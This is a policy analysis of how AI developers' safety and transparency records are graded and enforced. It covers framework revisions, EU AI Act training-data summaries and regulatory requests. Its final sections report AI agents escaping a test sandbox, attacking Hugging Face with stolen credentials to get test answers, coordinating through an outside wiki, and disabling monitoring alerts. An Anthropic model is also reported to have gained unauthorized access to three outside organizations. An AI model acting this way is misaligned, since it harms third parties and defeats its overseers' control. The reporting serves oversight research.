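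A better test compares plants that had to plan with similar plants that didn't. In the 1990s, 14 US states adopted laws that made factories plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared plants in those states with plants elsewhere, using data on just over 31,000 plants in total. Plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash put the difference in release reductions at nearly 60,000 pounds.

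Bennear's result is good evidence that making companies write plans can reduce harm even when the law sets no target, and it is much better evidence on that question than anything in takedown research. But wasted chemicals cost money, so a factory that has to look for waste may find changes that save more than they cost. An AI developer that has to look for risks will more often find that it needs to delay a release or restrict a popular feature, which loses money. In that case, a plan is much less likely to change what the company does.

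If planning works by uncovering cheap savings, its gains should shrink once a factory has made the obvious changes. Some of the experts whose discussion Coglianese and Nash summarize expected the opposite, because new information takes time to reach the engineers who design the next product. Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, followed nearly 6,500 plants from 1988 to 2003 and found that state pollution-prevention programs cut average annual releases by 11% to 15%. That average could reflect a steady effect or a large one that faded. The programs also included grants, hotlines and awards, so planning duties alone may have reduced releases by less.

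Ramirez Harrington, in *Effectiveness of State Pollution Prevention Programs and Policies*, studied plants owned by S&P 500 companies between 1991 and 2001 and also found that state laws reduced releases, though the effects varied by policy instrument. Bui and Kapon found that filing fees and non-reporting penalties affected releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor, a distinction that matters for AI.

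All three studies used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database in which plants report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore be under-reporting. Still, pounds of a chemical mean the same thing at every plant, while AI developers have no common unit for dangerous medical advice, let alone for help with weapons. In a report, the US National Academies suggest tracking near misses in industries where disasters are too rare to show whether a rule works. For AI, these might include misuse attempts that nearly got past a model's safeguards.

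Other programs did less well. About 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary scheme that the US Environmental Protection Agency launched in 1998, and they could show progress since 1992. Jason Scott Johnston found that many of their improvements came before the scheme began. AI developers could similarly present testing they already did as the result of a new law. In a survey of 3,200 factories by Richard Andrews and colleagues, those whose customers had made them adopt a formal environmental system reported better energy use, better recycling and fewer spills, but their other results were no different from those of factories without such a system. AI developers' customers could demand documents in the same way, with similarly uneven results.

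### When judges accept a policy as proof

The pollution studies don't show how having a plan affects a company in court. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 is closer to the AI proposals. If a business has a written cybersecurity program that follows a recognized framework, the law gives it an affirmative defense against tort suits over a data breach. A fair test would compare how often breaches occurred and what share of victims recovered money, before and after the law, in Ohio and in similar states. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because a company with a better program may detect breaches that others miss.

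More direct evidence on courts comes from US employment discrimination law. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) used court opinions to test the argument that Edelman later set out in *Working Law*. They found that judges came to treat grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies as signs that an employer obeyed the law.

A later article by Krieger, Best and Edelman, *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, examines a representative sample of federal opinions from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Employers were much more likely to win when the judge inferred from the existence of a policy that the employer hadn't discriminated, without seriously examining whether the policy worked.

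Part of this association could run the other way. A judge who already thinks the employer did nothing wrong may mention its policy as one more reason, so the policy may sometimes have changed only how the judge explained the result. Written opinions also leave out most disputes that settle, and a policy could affect settlements too if employees' lawyers expect judges to defer to it.

Brackwater's lawyers could use a safety framework in the same way if the dead man's family sued for negligence. A judge might infer from a long framework and a dedicated safety team that the company was careful. A more skeptical judge would ask whether anyone had tested advice about heart medication, what the test showed and what the company changed. Colorado's presumption of care, since repealed, would have made courts start by presuming the company was careful. Such deference matters less under the Product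 Liability Directive, where liability doesn't depend on carelessness.

### Why a company might stop at the minimum

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, built a mathematical model of how an AI company can have acceptable documents and a harmful product. In this outcome, which they call proxy compliance, the company meets the visible requirement but reduces harm by less than would be best for society.

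In the model, an AI vendor chooses how easy its system is to audit and how much effort to put into reducing harm. A business customer buys the system only if its auditability reaches a required minimum, and then decides how closely to monitor it. Monitoring benefits the customer only if it can act on what it finds, for instance by getting compensation or moving to a competitor. Acting on findings becomes harder once the customer has built its work around the system. The regulator can penalize the vendor only with usable evidence.

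The vendor therefore stops at the minimum level of auditability. Going further would cost money and give the regulator more evidence, without winning more customers. The vendor reduces harm only while the expected penalties it avoids exceed the cost of the reduction.

In the worked example, the probability of harm is 0.6 − *e*, where *e* is the vendor's effort. Effort costs *e*²/2, so its marginal cost is *e*. The harm and the penalty are both 1, and the minimum auditability is 0.2. Without monitoring, the regulator gets evidence with probability 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18%. Each extra unit of effort then saves the vendor 0.18 in expected penalties, so the vendor chooses *e* = 0.18. Monitoring by a customer that can't easily leave raises this to 0.23. The socially optimal effort is 0.6, because each unit of effort prevents 1 unit of expected harm at a marginal cost of at most 0.6.

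| Situation | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Vendor makes no effort | 60% |
| Documents produce no evidence, customer can't easily leave | 51% |
| Documents produce some evidence, customer can't easily leave | 37% |
| Same documents, customer can leave more easily | 27% |
| Minimum auditability doubled, customer can't easily leave | 25% |
| Strong independent audits, customer can leave more easily | 0% |

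Burnat and Davidson calculated the 37%, 27% and 0% results. The 51% and 25% come from solving their equations with one number changed, and they show how much the result depends on what an outsider can learn from a document. Requiring more auditability helps a lot here because auditability, by definition, produces evidence. A longer document that reveals nothing would not change the result.

In the model, enough auditing eliminates proxy compliance, however hard it is for customers to leave, provided the auditors really are independent and penalties follow. Liability tied directly to harm also works, and it doesn't rely on evidence that the vendor controls. Burnat and Davidson note that the Product Liability Directive only approximates this, since claimants still have to show that the product was defective.

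The percentages are illustrative. The model assumes one vendor, one customer and one round, and that everyone knows how large the risk is. Reputation plays no part, and the customer cares only whether the documents meet the minimum. Real customers try out competing products and talk to each other, which gives vendors more reason to reduce harm than they have in the model. But vendors often know more about the risks than their customers do, which could make things worse. The model shows that a sensible company could end up in proxy compliance without lying to anyone, but it can't show how common that is.

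The takedown evidence suggests two predictions that researchers can test. Companies' documents should stay close to the legal minimum regardless of how much harm their products cause. Where outsiders gain real access, the gap between a company's own test results and independent ones should narrow.

### What disaster investigations add

*Proxy Compliance* explains why some documents stop at the minimum. Accident investigations show that a company can also have the right information on record and ignore it. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw lessons for AI from disasters such as the Challenger explosion and Chernobyl. They assume that safety depends on how people, machines and incentives work together, so a model that passes its tests may still be part of a dangerous service.

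Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX had already performed well in a military tanker. The two versions differed in important ways that pilots didn't know about, and fatal crashes followed. An AI developer could make the same mistake by relying on safety tests of an earlier model, or of the same model without the tools that customers will connect to it.

Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test that showed the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. It then changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, bond losses set off the run that destroyed the bank. An AI developer that found its model close to a danger threshold and then raised the threshold would be doing something similar. A regulator that saw only the latest version of the developer's framework might not notice the change, so earlier versions and the reasons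 for each change are worth keeping.

Kroll and colleagues think documentation helps only if people use it while making decisions. They say records that companies fill in afterward may be useless, or even harmful if the volume hides a real risk. That is plausible, and their cases are useful evidence of how a safety procedure can fail. But the cases can't establish how often this happens, because Kroll and colleagues chose only ones that ended in disaster. The sample leaves out companies that ignored a warning and had no accident, as well as companies whose records prevented one.

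An error budget is an example of a procedure that can change a decision. Engineers who keep large internet services running often work with one, which is an amount of failure that managers agree in advance to tolerate. Once a service has used up its budget, the team delays new features until the service is reliable again. Leaders can usually overrule the delay, but they then have to explain why in a written review. An outsider with access to the records could check whether launches stopped when a service exceeded its budget. The same check would work on an AI developer that set its danger thresholds before testing and kept a dated record of what it did when a model reached one.

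## Reading the records AI developers have published

Developers normally don't publish their dated notes on what they did when a model reached a danger threshold. But anyone can read the training-content summaries that the AI Act requires and the safety frameworks that most of the largest developers publish. A useful record contains statements that an outsider can act on or could find to be false. If a company writes only that it trained on publicly available information, its record isn't useful, because the same is true of almost every large model.

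### How to grade a training-content summary

Blankvoort and colleagues designed a quality test with 242 questions about a summary. Some cover small details, such as whether the provider gave its name, with a separate question for its contact details. An evaluator scores each answer 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or unintelligible, then multiplies the score by a weight for the question's importance.

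The questions produce two grades, transparency and usefulness. Transparency combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. Usefulness combines accessibility and comprehension, and is meant to show whether someone such as a copyright owner could use the information. The test averages the scores within each of eight parts of the document, averages the parts, and converts the result to a letter from A+ to F.

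The test weights each part equally and drops follow-up questions that don't apply. A provider that truthfully says it scraped no websites can therefore get full marks for that part with a one-word answer, while one that scraped millions has dozens of questions to answer. The image-model company Bria AI, which trained only on licensed data, scored 100% for transparency on scraped data. Grades partly reflect how simple the training data was.

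Evaluators also can't see the training data, so they can catch contradictions but not well-written falsehoods. One person scored the first summaries, and a second reviewed the scores with the first. They recorded no disagreements, but this is a weaker check than scoring separately.

### From 5 summaries to 80

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, five days after the duty to publish a summary took effect. In December, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reproduced everything that OpenAI, Google and Mistral, all signatories to the Code of Practice, had written about the training data of their newest flagship models. There was one paragraph from each company. OpenAI's listed public information from the internet, information from partners, and information from users, human trainers and researchers.

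An exhaustive search had found five summaries by January 12, 2026. The best, for the Swiss AI Initiative's open model Apertus, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The worst, a file that accompanied Microsoft's Phi-4 model, scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft hadn't labelled the file as the legally required summary. It had answered a question about training on public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

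In March, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz still couldn't find a summary from any leading developer (*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, 2026). They argued that if small teams could write one without being overburdened, well-funded laboratories could too. They and Open Future suspected that companies were waiting because the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone.

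In January, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were working on understanding the requirements, and Mistral didn't respond. Blankvoort and colleagues also asked the four providers whose summaries they had graded to discuss the results. Only the Apertus team had replied by the time the researchers wrote up their findings. It accepted the criticisms and promised to take them into account next time, but its next summary's transparency grade fell from A to B+.

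| Date | Summaries found | Models that seemed to lack one |
|---|---|---|
| January 12, 2026 | 5 | Not counted |
| August 7, 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

The August count comes from the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and the December count comes from the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the lab, which is part of Trinity College Dublin.

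The timing is fairly good evidence that the threat of fines got companies to publish. The legal duty was the same in March as in August, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2. By August 7, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral all had summaries online. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Those requests may have produced some of the later growth.

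But the count would have risen anyway, because developers released many new models during the year and the researchers learned where to look. Some summaries may have been online for weeks before anyone at the lab found them. Microsoft wrote 12 of the 16 summaries still ungraded in December, and several of those cover old models such as Phi-1, from 2023, which wouldn't need a summary until August 2027 at the earliest.

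The share of models without a summary didn't improve either, at 20 of 59 (34%) in August and 46 of 126 (37%) in December. The comparison is rough because the lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary and one summary can cover several related models. Still, enforcement seems to have produced many more documents without reducing the share of models that lack a summary.

### Why the largest developers get Cs and Ds

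The first summaries from leading developers were mostly mediocre. In August they averaged about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness, and the lab concluded that most providers were trying to "box-tick their way out" of real compliance. The December tracker showed a wide gap between the grades of the large companies and those of the small open projects.

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
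|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
| OpenLLM France | 2 | A | B+ to A+ |
| Hugging Face | 1 | B+ | B+ |
| SpeakLeash | 1 | B+ | C+ |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |

A company's grade hardly varies from one model to the next. All six of OpenAI's summaries got the same pair of grades, and so did all five of Mistral's. Each company seems to decide once how much to reveal and then apply that decision to everything it releases.

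The small projects do have an easier job, because much of their data is simple or already public. They also risk less by being frank. A large developer that lists the websites it scraped may be creating evidence for a copyright lawsuit. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual scoring of AI companies, that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one such case. Because of that legal risk, it may be sensible for a large developer to aim for a C.

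The most important gap was the list of crawled websites. The template asks for the most heavily scraped domains, but in August the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had named any. Most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not the version they used. Common Crawl releases a new snapshot every few weeks, so the name alone is almost useless to a newspaper that wants to know which snapshots to search for its own articles.

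Mistral didn't name its crawlers, so website owners wouldn't know which ones to block. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method for filtering illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it did. Google published one document for a family of models, though it had trained them differently. xAI's summary for Grok had nothing about child sexual abuse material in the part on removing illegal content. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for the related GPT-5.6 Sol, and it put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from the models' documentation.

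Most of this would be easy to fix. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Recommendations*, advise providers to follow the template exactly, to write that a question doesn't apply instead of leaving it blank, to keep old versions available, and not to send readers to other documents for the answers. They also want the AI Office to host all the summaries on one website. That would solve the problem of finding them, but it wouldn't make vague summaries more specific.

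A more interesting objection, from Open Future, is that complete lists might be nearly identical because all the major developers train on roughly the same public web. In that case, a publisher would learn little from comparing two companies' lists, but either list would still help it prove in court that a company had copied its site.

California's AB 2013 also requires developers to post summaries of their training data. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), academics who promoted such disclosures as "nutrition facts for AI" helped bring about both laws. The comparison is flawed because a novelist who finds her book on a training list can't take it out of the model, whereas a shopper can put food back after reading the label. Even an A+ summary doesn't show that the model copies less, though it gives the novelist a better chance of complaining to the right company.

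### Changes to safety frameworks that readers would miss

A safety framework is a set of promises, so readers also need to know when a developer changes it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often AI developers change these promises without listing the changes.

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every available public version of twelve developers' frameworks and any explanations the companies had published for their revisions. Zhu followed 710 commitments through twelve revisions. In the study, a commitment is any statement that the company will, may or does follow some practice. A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, the threshold that triggers it, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the company discloses, or what happens as a result. Rewording or renumbering a commitment is not a material change.

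Each material change then falls into one of three groups. It is announced if someone who read only the company's explanation would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the explanation mentions the commitment, or a recognizable group of commitments, but not what happened to it. Otherwise it is silent. The silent revision rate has two versions:

- Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
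- Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Suppose a company makes 20 material changes and leaves 8 of them out of its changelog. Another 5 are covered only by a line such as "we updated our security commitments". The strict omission rate counts these 5 partly announced changes as omissions, giving 13/20, or 65%. The lenient rate counts only the other 8, giving 8/20, or 40%. A reader could find the 5 partly announced changes by comparing the old and new security sections line by line.

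Across the eight revisions that came with an explanation in prose or a list, 252 of 392 material changes were silent or partly announced, a strict rate of 64%. The lenient rate was 30%. By the strict standard, 70% of changes that weakened a commitment were silent, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

One of Google DeepMind's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. It originally applied to a model "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", so an outsider could at least have argued about whether research had doubled in speed. The revised version refers only to "historical rates". DeepMind's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened", but nobody can show that a company missed a threshold that has no number or date.

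In an early version, OpenAI promised to keep enabling external research and government access. The next version replaced this promise with an optional clause about outside evaluators, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned the change. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions, so its silent revision rate cannot be calculated.

Anthropic shows both good and bad practice. It published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for five of the seven revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but not for the largest, version 3.0, which made 86 material changes. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening promises to act alone, but 58 of the 86 changes were silent by the strict standard. One removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

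Longer explanations didn't help much, but those with more separate items tended to leave out less, though eight revisions are too few to be sure. California requires a developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material modification, and the EU's Code calls for a changelog that covers how and why the framework changed. A company can meet either requirement with a paragraph about themes. Zhu proposes that the law require a list of every material change and its direction, which a reader could check against the text.

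### How far to trust the silent revision rate

The finding that 75% of changes weakened a commitment needs the most careful reading. It refers to 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments, and "weakened" includes removing a commitment or moving it to another document. The 306 exclude 173 commitments that companies added. With those included, the share falls to 48% of material changes. The 75% doesn't show that companies became less careful, because new promises can make up for old ones and a company may have good reason to drop a promise that proved unworkable.

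The rate also depends on how finely one divides a document. If a company loosens three rules about access to its servers and mentions only that it revised server security, the study counts three partly announced changes, while a count by section would give one. When Zhu recalculated by section, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

The 64% figure excludes the most open revisions, which are redlined and score zero by definition, and the least open, which have no explanation and can't be scored. It therefore describes companies that gave incomplete explanations.

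AI models did most of the coding. A version of Anthropic's Claude made the first pass, the same model repeated it three times, and two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 changes. No person other than Zhu coded anything independently. On whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent, the two other models agreed with the final codes at about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether a change was fully or only partly announced, which affects the strict rate but not the lenient one. The two models' strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, against 58% under the final codes.

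Anthropic's framework accounts for 165 of the 392 changes, so Claude was judging its own maker's document for 42% of the material. Favoritism should have made Anthropic's rates unusually low, but its two revisions scored 56% and 67%, and leaving them out raises the overall strict rate only from 64% to 66%. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that readers can't rely on companies' own explanations, but weaker evidence of the exact proportion of changes those explanations miss. It also doesn't establish motive, as Zhu stresses, since whoever writes a changelog may simply remember the additions better.

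### Scores for openness and for promises

Other researchers have scored AI companies much more broadly. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, the latest edition, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators covering what went into a company's main model, the model itself, and what happens once people use it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney each scored 14.

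The fall is partly due to changes in method. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, explains that the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy. They also added companies that score badly. But Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, and some companies stopped publishing information they had published before. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer discloses how much computing and energy it used in training.

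The score also reflects how willing a company is to answer questions. In 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Mistral, and Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. The average had risen from 37 to 58 the year before, when the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Public scoring can bring out information, which is encouraging, but the gain didn't last.

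The index measures disclosure, not safety. A company could earn a point for describing a risk test on which its model did badly. A high score also doesn't mean that a company publishes other documents. IBM had the highest score in the index's history, and Writer, which makes AI for businesses, was also in the top group. A year later, the AI Accountability Lab's tracker had no training-content summaries from either company and listed four IBM models and two Writer models as missing one.

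One gap more directly related to safety is that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. A model that has seen the questions in training can score well without the ability the test is supposed to measure. Without knowing the overlap, readers can't tell how far to trust the published test results.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is more directly about safety. It compares twelve developers' frameworks with 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Writing "we may consider" pausing development earned less credit than writing "we will". Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and almost none had a way to look for dangers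 outside its existing categories.

The benchmark is what mature industries do after decades of accidents, so the low scores are less damning than they look. A more useful comparison is with an imaginary company that matched the best competitor on each criterion, which would score 54%. The typical framework scores a third of that, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

A high score still wouldn't show that a model was safe. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was any good. A developer that set its danger threshold far too high could score well for having set one. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy and doesn't reflect the 86 changes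 made in version 3.0.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that 16 companies had kept eight promises they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting the models from theft. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched the companies' publications up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple scored lowest, with 13%.

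A "no" means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that keeps its promises quietly gets the same score as one that ignores them. This matters most for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since describing the defenses in detail could help a thief. Eleven companies scored zero there and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but that can't be right if eleven scored zero and nobody scored above 66.7%.)

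A "yes" can be just as uninformative. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and sound, the best result for any promise, partly because companies that make neither got full marks. Wang and colleagues award credit for a constructive step whatever else the company does, so Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

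Eight companies appear in both this study and the scoring of frameworks. The table lists their results next to the December grades for how useful their training-content summaries were.

| Company | White House promises | Safety framework | Usefulness of training summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | D+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | D+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | F to C |
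| Amazon | 67% | 18% | C+ |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | C+ |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | C |

The two safety columns rank the companies in nearly the same order. Both scores may reflect real care, or companies with large policy teams may write more of the documents that earn points in both studies. The ranking by training summaries is roughly the reverse, with OpenAI and Anthropic near the bottom. The scores come from different years and cover only eight companies, but a company's openness about how it tests for dangerous abilities is a poor guide to its openness about whose work it copied.

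## Checking the records against what happened

OpenAI scored highest for keeping its White House promises and second for its safety framework. Both scores measured what the company had published. In July 2026, hundreds of its AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from a test environment and spent two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's documents did not show how closely its staff were watching those tests.

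Regulators can find out more than readers can, because the EU AI Act lets them demand internal files, test a model themselves and fine a company for a misleading answer. They gained these powers on August 2, twelve days after OpenAI announced the break-in.

### How the AI Office gets past a document

According to Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it asks a provider about its practices without making a formal demand. If a dialogue doesn't resolve a concern, the Office can invoke four articles of the Act.

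| Article | Power | What it adds to the company's own account |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Files the company didn't volunteer |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, or appoint experts to do it | Results from tests the company didn't choose |
| 93 | Order the provider to meet a duty, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | A change in what the company does |
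| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A cost for breaking the rules |

The sequence makes vague documents riskier for the provider. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model when the answers to a request don't contain enough to judge compliance, so a company that answers vaguely may have its model tested by outside experts. The Commission can also fine a company for an incomplete answer or for refusing access to the model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Before it issues an order under Article 93, it usually talks to the provider, which can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

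Suppose a cardiologist complains that Brackwater's model tells patients to stop taking heart medication. The AI Office requests the company's tests of medical advice and finds none about heart drugs. The Office's experts ask the model 500 questions about them and get dangerous advice in 15 answers, a 3% failure rate that appears in none of Brackwater's files. The Office can order Brackwater to complete its documentation. But it can order the company to reduce a risk only if the evaluation raises serious concern about systemic risk, and bad advice to individual patients may not qualify.

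The Office can't test every provider like this. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), and within a month more than 30 companies had requests to answer. So it depends on other people to tell it where to look. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on someone else's model. Whistleblowers may be the most valuable, because an employee can point to a test that nobody ran. But many employees who would know work in the United States, where European rules against retaliation may not protect them. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, in effect since January 2026, protects whistleblowers there, but mainly those whose job is safety.

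### Four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24 under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, thought the title misleading. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their safety duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release.

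The Commission confirmed on September 1 that more than 30 companies also had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen said it had contacted developers that hadn't published a training-content summary or hadn't answered informal questions. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one followed by a fine.

The best-known laboratories may not have received requests in this round. According to Cornelißen, the requests went mainly to companies that weren't already talking to the AI Office informally, and the Commission didn't say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. Informal talks are quicker, so a small office has good reason to use them. But the fine for a misleading answer applies to formal requests, so a company takes less risk by being vague in informal talks.

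On September 5 OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier wouldn't say when. The date mattered because the Act requires reports "without undue delay" and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks. On September 11 Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By then ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

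The AI Office made formal demands of both companies in the autumn, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported on October 14. The requests covered the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing. The Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report. This is fairly strong evidence that voluntary records can be inadequate, because both companies had published accounts of their incidents and the regulator still lacked what it needed.

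The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after its powers began, the Commission had issued no orders or fines to either company. That is not especially slow for an investigation, but nobody yet knows whether a large provider will face any consequences for a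 thin record.

### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that legal experts questioned in October whether the AI Act covers incidents during testing. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on experimental models. A company could argue that its duties begin with release.

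The Commission can point to Article 55, which requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Commission's guidelines also date a model's life from its main training run. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This seems the better reading of Article 55, because the word "development" would otherwise add very little, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

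The answer determines how much the required documents can reveal about a dangerous experiment. Brackwater starts training on February 1, 2027, and must submit its Model Report by July 1. Between those dates, the AI Office has only a notice about computing and a safety framework describing the company's plans. If an agent escaped in April and the exclusion applied, Brackwater could reasonably argue that it had nothing to report.

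### What OpenAI had promised before the break-in

According to California's complaint, as summarized in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used a shared message board, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, taking some 17,600 actions. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, while METR, an independent evaluator that investigated, thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

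OpenAI had made two kinds of relevant promise, one of them about containment. It had assured the public that it tested models in secure research environments, known as sandboxes, which were strong enough to keep the models from doing damage outside. OpenAI's own report of August 26 shows that this promise failed. The company acknowledged that its experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and had compromised parts of its research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

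The other promise concerned monitoring. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, calls for continuous and robust monitoring, and California alleges that the company never put such monitoring in place. OpenAI hasn't conceded this, but it has told the state that it learned of the escape only when Hugging Face informed it, days after the attack. A good monitoring system could miss one attack, but missing hundreds of agents for more than two days suggests that the system was weak or didn't cover these experiments.

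When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed a binding agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Such a committee might still have missed the problem, because it could approve each model and overlook a flaw in the sandbox they all share.

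In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the safety commitments in its framework when it launched GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model that the company classed as high-risk for cyberattacks. The claim had legal weight because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and forbids misleading statements about compliance (Fortune, 2026). The group could dispute OpenAI's compliance only because the framework contained commitments.

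OpenAI had notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act by August 26, according to Euractiv. The Code of Practice allows five days for the first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. If that limit applied, and OpenAI knew by July 21, when it announced the incident, the report was due by July 26. It is unclear whether OpenAI met that deadline. The reporting period began only after the attack was over, because OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening.

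### What changed afterward

OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It paused training of its most capable models on September 25 and resumed on October 1. It also published technical reports, commissioned independent ones, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals.

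These are real changes in response to a specific harm, but it is harder to establish whether they reduced the danger. Early in October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. Later that month METR, an outside reviewer, found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

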